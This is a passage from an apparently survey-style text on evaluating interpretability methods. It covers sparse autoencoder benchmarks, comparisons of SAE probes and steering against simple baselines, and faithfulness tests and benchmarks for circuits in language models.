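| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.60 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | −0.64 |

SCR ranked a perfect SAE, which Chanin built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones, although the metric looks reasonable with ten latents removed. TPP had a higher correlation, 0.42, when he tested it on features the SAEs were too small to represent. Sparse probing agreed better with the known answers but could hardly distinguish good SAEs from mediocre ones. With 16 latents, its accuracy for single features was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

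Some of the better metrics can miss a broken decoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a Gemma Scope SAE so that each latent had another latent's direction, which made the SAE useless for reconstructing activations or editing the model. Its scores on both kinds of probing and on automated interpretability changed by no more than 0.001, because those tests never use the decoder. SCR and TPP fell to about zero, and RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290. An SAE with random weights did worse on all six metrics, though it still scored about 0.74 on both kinds of probing.

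Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP and treating the 113-dataset probing score as the most reliable of the metrics tested. The evidence against SCR and TPP is strongest when researchers remove many latents. When they remove only a few, the evidence is more mixed and comes largely from one language model and one family of artificial models. Across variations of SynthSAEBench, SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, but Chanin trained only five SAEs for each variation.

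Matryoshka's good results in SAEBench do not depend on SCR and TPP alone. It also led on absorption, which Chanin did not audit, and on probing and RAVEL, which did better in the audit. It also had the best latents in SynthSAEBench, which uses known features instead of these metrics. The many smaller improvements that researchers have claimed from a single run of SAEBench have much less support.

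## Comparing sparse autoencoders with simple baselines

SAEBench can show that one SAE is better than another, but not that either was worth training, since a simpler method might do the same job better. In late 2024 and early 2025, several groups began to check this by comparing SAEs with established methods on practical tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) argued that if SAEs help people understand networks, they should improve results on some real task that is hard to fake. They knew of only a few published cases where SAEs had done so, each limited to a single example.

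### Removing hazardous knowledge

Unlearning means making a model lose some dangerous knowledge while keeping the rest. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried this on two small Gemma models with test questions about hazardous biology. They picked out latents related to biology. Setting the activations of these latents to zero was ineffective, so they had to use negative values, which an SAE never produces by itself. Changing a single latent this way could make a model fail some of the questions, with few side effects outside biology.

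However, Farrell and colleagues had to change several latents at once to remove several topics, and the side effects were at least as large as those of Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, an existing fine-tuning method. The researchers concluded that either SAEs or the ways of intervening on them would have to improve before the approach could compete.

SAEBench took its unlearning metric from this experiment, and other researchers have continued the work. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) disputes the negative conclusion and defends a version that fixes latents at chosen values only under certain conditions. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) is a more recent attempt.

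### Probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues chose probing as their task because people already use probes in practice, for example to detect signs of unsafe behaviour. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Their ordinary probes used the activations of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text. Their SAE probes used a small number of Gemma Scope latents instead, usually 16 or 128. To choose them, the researchers calculated

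$$\left|\,\bar z_i^{\,\text{yes}} - \bar z_i^{\,\text{no}}\,\right|$$

for each latent $i$, where the two terms are its average activations on the "yes" and "no" training examples, and kept the latents with the largest differences.

SAE probes seemed most likely to help when the training data were poor. If latents correspond to concepts, a probe that has to choose among a few of them should need fewer examples and be less easily misled by noise. The researchers therefore varied the quality of the data and measured each probe's AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random "yes" example than to a random "no" example. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

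They also wanted to avoid crediting SAEs with wins due to chance, since with enough SAE probes, one will beat the baseline on almost any test set. So they imagined a practitioner who trains several kinds of probe, picks the one with the best AUC on validation data, and uses it on the test data. They then checked whether adding SAE probes to the practitioner's options improved the test AUC. Adding them can also lower it. For example, if an ordinary probe has an AUC of 0.90 on the validation data and 0.91 on the test data, while an SAE probe has 0.91 and 0.89, the practitioner would switch to the SAE probe and the test AUC would drop by 0.02.

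| Condition | What the researchers varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing (up to 1,024 balanced examples) | Slight loss |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Imbalanced data | 5% to 95% "yes" examples | No meaningful gain |
| Noisy labels | Up to half of the labels flipped | No meaningful gain |
| Shifted data | Eight test sets with changes such as a new language | Often worse than logistic regression |

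Validation scores predict test scores poorly when data is noisy or shifted, so the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, the standard linear probe. One shifted task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the test examples into French, because it did not activate on the French phrase.

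The study also explains why earlier work had been more encouraging. Anthropic researchers had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting biology-related misuse. They had used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, which is helpful when the evidence is spread over many tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their datasets, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baseline in that comparison still used only the last token. They then gave the baseline access to the whole text too, with a probe of the form

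$$\sum_t \text{softmax}_t(x_t\cdot q)\,(x_t\cdot v)$$

where $x_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$. The learned vector $q$ determines how much each token counts, and $v$ determines how strongly it suggests "yes". The SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post accompanying the paper, describes this as a pattern in which promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline. The researchers say they "really wanted SAEs to win", which makes their negative result more credible, as does its replication on Llama 3.1 8B with a different set of SAEs.

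SAEs did better at exposing faults in the datasets. One latent that seemed to detect bad grammar often disagreed with the labels in CoLA, a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Many of the disputed sentences were ungrammatical, and a majority vote of three language models suggested that 25% of the labels were wrong. A classifier using only this latent did considerably better than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, but the two were about equally accurate overall, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. Logistic regression could also reveal that many labels were wrong.

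### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported a similar comparison on a single task of practical value. They trained probes to detect when a user wants help with something harmful, even if the request contains a jailbreak, which is text meant to defeat the model's safety training. They used different datasets and jailbreaks for the final test than for training. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to count the words in a dangerous question.

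The researchers expected ordinary probes to do better on familiar data but thought sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes might do better on unfamiliar data. An ordinary probe can use any pattern in the activations, including accidental ones, and a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should be less able to do this. Instead, the ordinary linear probe did better on the unfamiliar data, with an AUC above 0.999. Single-latent probes could not fit even the training data, and probes with more latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but clearly worse on unfamiliar data.

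The SAEs did not capture some of the information the probes needed. When the researchers trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, its AUC on unfamiliar data dropped by 0.048. They also suspected that the SAEs had not seen enough conversations in training. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap between the SAE probes and the ordinary one.

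The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs in one respect. In an early version of the training data, only harmless examples contained questions, which the researchers noticed because an SAE latent for question marks separated the two classes so well. They corrected the data before training either kind of probe, so the ordinary probe also benefited from a correction that SAEs had helped them make.

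This study and the one on 113 datasets share two researchers, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, and both rely mainly on Gemma Scope, so they are not independent. The DeepMind team cited both studies, along with the work on unlearning and a benchmark from Stanford, when it explained why it was cutting back on SAE research.

### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced the benchmark *AxBench* in January 2025 to test both detection and steering. Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations, for example to make it mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about something else. They used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts were automatically generated descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, taken from Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAEs, so every concept came with a latent that supposedly represented it.

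For the other methods, a language model wrote 144 training examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. The simplest of these methods, difference of means, subtracts the average activation vector for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it:

$$w = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}$$

Researchers detect the concept by measuring how far an activation vector points along $w$, and they steer the model by adding a multiple of $w$ to its activations.

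In the steering test, GPT-4o-mini gave each answer a 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept ($c$), followed the user's instruction ($i$) and read as fluent English ($f$). The overall score was their harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A zero for any of the three makes the score zero, so it does not help to repeat "bridge" until the text is incoherent. The table shows averages over the four layers, with detection measured by AUC.

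| Method | How it works | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Instructs a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tunes small edits to the activations | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small set of added parameters | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | Subtracts one average from another | 0.942 | 0.239 |
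| SAE | Uses the latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE-A | Uses the latent that best fits the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Learns a direction that separates the examples | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Bag of words | Counts words, without using the model's activations | 0.914 | – |

SAEs scored lower than prompting in both tests, and lower than difference of means, which needs only a few labelled examples and some subtraction. (ReFT-r1 is Wu and colleagues' own method.) Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor descriptions from Neuronpedia accounted for some of the SAEs' failure at detection. When they used the training examples to find a better latent, the SAE detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the best methods.

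Word counts alone scored 0.914 on the detection test, so doing well on it did not require much understanding of the model. Wu and colleagues attributed the high score to statistical quirks in text written by language models. Steering is harder to do well without understanding the model, and methods' steering scores were only weakly related to their detection scores. The linear probe was among the best methods at detection but among the worst at steering, and SAE-A steered no better than the ordinary SAE despite being much better at detection.

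### Choosing better latents

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argued that AxBench had used the wrong latents, since a latent's description may not match its effects. One latent in an early layer of Gemma activated on the word "primary". Strongly amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A latent in a later layer made the model write coherently about hair.

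They proposed a quick test for useful latents. It starts with the 20 tokens that a latent's direction most favours when one translates it directly into the model's vocabulary. The researchers amplify the latent while the model reads a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and find which of the 20 tokens now ranks highest among the model's predictions. If that token has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, they calculate

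$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

The output score is $P$ with the latent amplified minus $P$ without amplification. Arad and colleagues discarded latents with low output scores and repeated AxBench's steering test on Gemma 2 9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun with all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, only output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
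| Difference of means, as AxBench reported | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1, as AxBench reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as AxBench reported | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as AxBench reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

This is a large improvement, but better selection explains only part of it. At layer 31, the score had already risen from 0.140 to 0.387 before the researchers removed any latents. They suggest that different test instructions or an unstable language-model judge may be responsible. A fair comparison would require rerunning the other methods under the same conditions. The filtered score also averages only the concepts whose latents passed, while the other methods were scored on all 500. Filtering does not help someone who wants to steer towards a concept whose latent failed the test.

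In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced Neuronpedia's descriptions with tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched latents to tags by checking which latents were active on which posts, then kept the 50 best matches from each site. For several sites, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Removing the output score from their selection procedure made only a modest difference, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the better labels.

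Prompting also scored higher with these labels, probably because "baseball" is easier to work into an answer than a typical Neuronpedia description. SAE steering nearly matched prompting at including the concept but still scored lower overall. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model and do not recommend it over prompting for practical use, but they value it as a way to check that a latent's label is right.

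Researchers are still looking for better ways to choose latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour are often not the best for steering towards it. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) describes a sparse method that beat a similar dense one on five of six task types under AxBench's scoring, though sometimes narrowly (1.399 against 1.389 in one case).

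Of AxBench's findings, prompting's lead has held up best. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports a score of 1.079 for its own version of the prompting baseline on Gemma 2 9B, almost the same as in AxBench. The claim that SAEs steer worse than difference of means now looks doubtful, at least for well-chosen latents.

### Were the SAEs badly trained?

Today's SAEs might perform poorly because of how they are trained, even if the idea behind them is sound. Delisle and Tan (2026) describe a serious training problem in many models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. A few activations are so large that most of the variation in a layer lies along a single direction. An SAE can get an excellent score by reconstructing this direction almost perfectly while neglecting everything else. Their SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B accounted for 99.96% of the variation in the activations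 but missed 33% of the variation outside the main direction.

Different training runs also rebuilt that direction from different latents. In GPT-2, on average, 47 of the 50 latents that mattered most to the model's predictions had no close match in a second run. Delisle and Tan address this by removing the direction before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards. In the affected models, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 latents then had a match in another run. But Gemma 2 was the least affected of the model families they tested, with 87% and 92% of the top latents matching even without this change. The poor results of 2025 came mainly from Gemma 2, so the flaw is unlikely to explain them.

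Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024 and found no statistically significant improvement in probing from newer designs under standard conditions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose latent directions had to stay close to their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.69 on sparse probing and 0.73 on editing facts, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.72 on both.

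This suggests that normal training did little to improve SAEs' results on these tests. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while accounting for 71% of the variation in the activations. Since the activations were sums of separate directions, as SAEs assume, a better training method could in principle recover many more features. But nobody has yet shown that such a method would close the gap with ordinary probes on the 113 datasets.

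### Discovery instead of detection

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the negative results all involve detecting, steering towards or unlearning a concept that the researcher has to name first. SAEs train without labels, so they should be more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for.

Their main example is a method Movva and others had developed for generating hypotheses about text. To find out why some news headlines attract more readers, the researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of headlines, picked the latents that best predicted the number of readers, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain topic attract more readers. The method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than prompting a language model directly, topic modelling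 or counting short phrases did, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

In the second example, from Anthropic, a language model had written a line of verse ending in "grab it" and was about to write the next, which would end in "rabbit". Using a close relative of SAEs, researchers found a "rabbit" latent active before the second line began, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. They confirmed this by intervening on the model. Training a probe for this would have been hard, because someone would first have had to guess that the model represented "rabbit" at that point.

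An unreliable latent also does less harm in discovery than in detection. A detector built on a latent for protest headlines will miss any protests that the latent misses. But a researcher who only wants a hypothesis from the latent can label the headlines by another method and test the hypothesis without the SAE.

This is a good explanation of the pattern, but claims about discovery need baselines too. The headline study had them, although one of its main researchers also co-wrote the argument for SAEs. For the rhyme example, Peng and colleagues cite the follow-up interventions but no comparison with a simpler method. Kantamneni and colleagues compared methods on a small discovery task. Using an SAE latent, they found that the AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end with a full stop, while the human ones more often ended with a space. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million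 tokens of other text and found that it was most active on punctuation, which would have led them to the same discovery. The SAE was mostly just more convenient, because Neuronpedia already had descriptions of its latents.

### What a lost comparison means

Marks, whose technique for removing bias from classifiers was the basis for SAEBench's SCR metric, thought that DeepMind's probing experiment provided little evidence about SAEs, because even an SAE that perfectly separated a model's concepts might not produce better probes. The experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts, and they might not, for reasons unrelated to SAEs. "Harmful intent", for example, may be a vague mixture of many concepts.

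Nanda replied that the size of the gap still mattered. He would have accepted a slightly worse SAE probe, but he thought a large gap implied that the SAE had not found the right concepts. He added that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not have been so hard to find tasks where they beat the baselines.

Another commenter pointed out that an ordinary probe is trained to detect a concept the researcher has chosen, whereas an SAE is supposed to find the concepts the model uses. The model might represent harmful intent slightly differently from how the labels define it. A latent for the model's version would match the labels less well than the probe does, but it might better predict what the model does next, such as whether it refuses a request. A fairer test would therefore compare how well the two methods predict the model's behaviour.

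A method can score higher than its competitors without showing how the model represents or uses information. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports an experiment on artificial data in which a linear probe kept an AUC of about 0.93 while its match with the true underlying factors fell to 0.07. SAEs matched or trailed linear probes in the same study. A high score from any probe shows only that the activations contain the information.

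Marks would prefer tests in which people use their understanding of the latents, for instance by rejecting those that look irrelevant. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried a small version of this, with a language model judging the latents' descriptions. Dropping the less relevant latents raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the shift had lowered it.

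Marks's own technique can remove a classifier's dependence on gender without the gender-labelled examples that an ordinary probe would need, because a person finds and deletes the relevant latents. But someone later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, and Marks conceded that the task had been easier than expected. He still thinks interpretability could help when nobody can collect data that separates the unwanted behaviour from the intended one. Another participant in the discussion doubted that this would happen in practice if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

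## Faithfulness scores and benchmarks for circuits

Researchers use probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to study what a network represents. A claim about a circuit goes further, because it implies that the components and connections left out of the circuit don't matter for the behaviour being explained. The natural test is to disable them and see whether the behaviour persists. This is like deleting pixels from an image, except that the deletion happens inside the network.

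### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The standard example is the circuit of 26 attention heads that Wang and colleagues found by hand in GPT-2 small. Its task, which they called indirect object identification (IOI), is to supply the missing name at the end of a sentence. If Mary and John went to the store and "John gave a drink to" someone, for example, the right name is "Mary". A language model gives each possible next token a score called a logit. Wang and colleagues measured success by the logit difference, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The full model's logit difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences of this kind. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

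To run the circuit alone, they replaced the activations of all the other heads with their averages over sentences that had the same structure but three different names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". These averages preserve the grammar but lose the information about which name occurs twice. The circuit's logit difference was about 3.10, which was 0.46 below the full model's, so they reported that it achieved 87% of the model's performance.

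That percentage assumes that a model with nothing left in it would score zero. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, use a formula that subtracts the score of the fully ablated model:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full network and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component ablated. If the fully ablated model had a logit difference of 0.50 (an invented figure), the IOI circuit's faithfulness would be

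$$\frac{3.10-0.50}{3.56-0.50} = \frac{2.60}{3.06} \approx 85\%$$

The formula has the same form as loss recovered for SAEs. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the ablated model, and 1 means it matches the full model. In the IOI study, Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads, so the model's MLP layers stayed intact when they tested the circuit. The model could not do the task without the MLP layers after the first.

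A faithful circuit can still be half an explanation. Suppose a network contains two copies of the same mechanism, and either is enough to produce the answer. One copy alone gets a perfect score. Something like this happens in GPT-2 small, where removing all the heads that normally copy the name lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. Wang and colleagues therefore added a criterion called completeness. If $F$ is the average logit difference and $M$ is the full model, then for every set $K$ of heads in the circuit,

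$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. In other words, the circuit and the model should respond in the same way when both lose the same heads. In the example with two copies, removing the known copy leaves the circuit with nothing, while the model carries on with the other.

There are too many sets of heads to test them all, so Wang and colleagues tested only some. When they removed random sets or whole groups of similar heads, the gaps were small. But when they searched for sets that made the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original logit difference. This showed that the circuit was incomplete, but the sets that produced the large gaps mixed heads from different groups in ways the researchers couldn't interpret.

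The third criterion, minimality, requires that every head in the circuit does something. For each head $v$, there should be a set $K$ for which removing $v$ as well makes a clear difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

Every head passed, although the weakest changed the result by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

The extra criteria were needed because a smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that lower the right name's score, was more faithful than the 26-head circuit. It came within 0.1 of the full model. Removing random sets or groups of heads showed that the smaller circuit was less complete, but the deliberate search found equally bad gaps in both.

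Later work has developed both ideas. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) finds redundant parts by combining two interventions: breaking parts of a working model and repairing parts of a broken one. If either of two parts can produce the answer, breaking one changes nothing, but repairing one when both are broken restores the answer. If the model needs both, breaking one loses the answer, and repairing only one doesn't restore it. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies statistical tests to six published circuits. It reports that for two of them, removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

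Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model answers by detecting which name occurs twice, then repeating the other name should cause errors. When they inserted "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John did not have this effect. They admitted that someone could have thought of this attack without the circuit.

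### Causal scrubbing

A faithfulness score does not measure whether researchers have correctly described what each head does. The circuit would still score 87% if every head had the wrong label. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed a stricter test in their 2022 paper *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. They worked at Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation behind most of the IOI study.

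Causal scrubbing starts with a hypothesis about what information each part of the model carries. Researchers then replace each part's activation with its activation on a different input, chosen so that the supposedly relevant information is the same. Parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis get activations from random inputs. If the hypothesis is right, these replacements should not hurt performance.

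Wang and colleagues found that the heads that turn attention away from "John" carry the fact that the repeated name was the second of the two, along with a weaker signal about which name was repeated. Suppose a hypothesis includes only the first of these. One could test it by replacing the heads' activations with those from "When Lisa and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", where the second name is also the repeated one. If the hypothesis were right, the model should still answer "Mary" with the same confidence. But the substitution would replace "John" with "Tom" in the weaker signal, so the logit difference should fall and expose the mistake. The ordinary faithfulness test can't detect this mistake because it leaves these heads' activations unchanged.

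The full procedure takes a great deal of computation because it treats every path from input to output separately, so that the same head can receive different replacement activations on different paths. In one layer of GPT-2 small, a path can skip the attention heads or go through one of 12, and can then skip the MLP or go through it. That gives 13 × 2 = 26 options per layer, and $26^{12}$, or about 95 quadrillion, paths through all 12 layers. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) described the approach as rigorous but often intractable, and left it out of their experiments. The procedure also requires a hypothesis about what the parts mean, which the automated methods that soon followed don't provide because they produce only a list of connections.

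### Hand-found circuits as the answer key

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the slowest part of the work, which is deciding which connections to keep. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts at the model's output and works backwards. At each connection, or edge, it substitutes the activation from a corrupted prompt, such as one with different names. It then measures how far the predictions have moved from the full model's, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. If $G$ is the full model, $H$ is what remains of it so far and $e$ is the edge, ACDC deletes the edge for good when

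$$D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H \setminus e) - D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

A higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the model should continue with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two other algorithms by treating published circuits as correct. At many thresholds, they measured the share of each circuit's edges that an algorithm recovered and the share of other edges it wrongly included. ACDC did best on three of the five tasks, but its results depended heavily on the choice of corrupted prompts and on the quantity it was meant to preserve.

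This turns circuit discovery into an ordinary classification problem, but the circuits treated as correct answers are only earlier hypotheses. Conmy, who had also worked on the IOI circuit, and his colleagues acknowledged that these circuits probably included unnecessary edges and missed important ones. The published IOI circuit has 1,041 edges and was incomplete by Wang and colleagues' own test, so if an algorithm found a missing part, it would count as a false positive. The comparison did reveal one real weakness in the algorithms, which tended to miss the heads that push against the right answer. Removing those heads improves performance, so an algorithm designed to preserve performance can discard them.

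Conmy and colleagues also used measures that don't require a known correct circuit to compare against. They plotted each circuit's KL divergence against its number of edges, and ran the algorithms on "reset" networks as a control. Some rival methods could find apparently good circuits even in the reset networks, which suggested that they were prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

Famous circuits are even less suitable as answer keys when the investigator is a language model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the main groups of heads in the IOI circuit but wrongly credits the work to Anthropic. An AI agent with that knowledge could match much of the published circuit without running an experiment.

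### How the choice of ablation changes the score

Miller and colleagues listed six choices that go into a faithfulness test, such as whether to ablate whole heads or single connections, and what to put in their place. They tabulated the methods of seven earlier studies, and no two were the same. They then varied the test for the IOI circuit:

| Change to the test | Effect on the faithfulness score |
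|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Substitute activations from another sentence instead of an average | Lower, though clearly so only for whole heads |
| Ablate at every word position instead of selected ones | Lower |
| Calculate the averages from more sentences | Higher |
| Use sentences where the repeated name comes first, not second | Higher |
| Average each sentence's percentage instead of dividing the two averages | Much higher |

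Some versions gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' description of their circuit, with specific connections at specific word positions, had a median score well over 100%, meaning that the circuit scored the right name above the wrong one by a wider margin than the model did.

To see the arithmetic behind the last row of the table, suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100% when the averages are compared. Scored on each sentence separately, it gets 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The real circuit scored in the tens of thousands of percent on a few sentences, so its good average came partly from large errors in opposite directions cancelling out. Miller and colleagues recommended that researchers also look at the worst cases.

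Miller and colleagues argued that no single ablation is correct, because the choice of ablation partly defines the task. If researchers set activations to zero, they also remove the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the components that compute it. If they instead replace activations with averages over sentences about three people, the model still has that information, and the circuit only has to choose the name. Both tasks are reasonable to study, so a faithfulness score means little unless the researchers say which one they intended, and two circuits scored with different ablations can't be ranked.

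### Several circuits, one behaviour

Even when the test is fixed, more than one explanation may pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions. The networks were small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and several interpretations of a single circuit. When they started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network, several algorithms passed, and the same algorithm could match different parts of the network.

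Exclusive or is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One can compute it as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both methods always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps, so saying that a network uses one is a different claim from saying that it uses the other. Méloux and colleagues found that the usual causal tests did not single out one explanation in any of their cases.

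These networks were tiny, and a large model that handles many tasks at once might allow fewer alternatives. But no one can list every candidate in a large model, so a researcher who finds one circuit with a good score usually doesn't know how many others would have scored as well. Méloux and colleagues suggest checking explanations against several complementary criteria as one response.

### Networks with known circuits

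Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by building the circuit themselves. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used for language models. One such program computes, at each position in a list of letters, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". For "a, x, b, x" it gives 0, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5.

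Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on this network, and it seemed to fail. Miller and colleagues traced the failure to the circuit that had been treated as correct. It included a connection that carries the position of each letter to an attention head. Positions don't depend on the letters, so substituting activations from another input changes nothing, while setting the connection to zero destroys the information. The connection therefore belongs in the correct circuit under zero ablation, but Conmy and colleagues had run their algorithms with substituted activations. When the correct circuit was defined using the same ablation as the algorithms, ACDC and both rivals recovered it perfectly. So even when every weight in a network is known, its "true" circuit depends on the choice of ablation.

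Compiled networks also differ from trained ones. *Tracr* acknowledges that they are limited in expressiveness and realism, and that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way. *InterpBench* (2024) aimed for more realism with 86 "semi-synthetic" transformers, whose weights are trained under a constraint. The training rewards a network when swapping activations inside the intended circuit has the effect that the program predicts, and when swapping them elsewhere has no effect. On these networks, ACDC was much better than one earlier method at finding the true circuit, but statistically indistinguishable from a newer gradient-based method.

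The networks in *InterpBench* are very small, and each does only one thing. The paper defends them as a minimum standard, arguing that a method that fails on them will not be faithful on a leading language model. That is plausible, but forcing a network to learn a chosen algorithm could produce odd arrangements that natural training never would, and a method might fail only on those. This problem is hard to avoid, because researchers don't know which algorithm a network has learned unless they force one on it, and then they don't know how natural the result is.

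### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

By 2025 researchers had many ways of finding circuits, and they usually tested each on one or two tasks with their own version of faithfulness. In April of that year, Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to provide a common test. It uses GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The main tasks are IOI, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and ARC, a collection of school science questions. GPT-2 small can do only IOI. Mueller and colleagues chose the colour questions and ARC because hardly anyone had studied them this way, and they worried that the field would keep improving its methods on the same few examples.

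Every prompt comes with fixed counterfactual prompts, which supply the replacement activations, so entrants can't choose a convenient ablation. Entrants upload their results to a public leaderboard, which scores them on private test data. For IOI, the private sentences contain names that don't appear in the public ones.

The first of MIB's two tracks is about finding circuits. Faithfulness depends on size, since a circuit that includes the whole model is perfectly faithful. MIB therefore asks for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards, and calculates two areas. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the edges, they are

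$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a circuit captures the parts that help the model get the right answer, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how much a circuit's behavior differs from the model's, including the model's mistakes, so lower is better.

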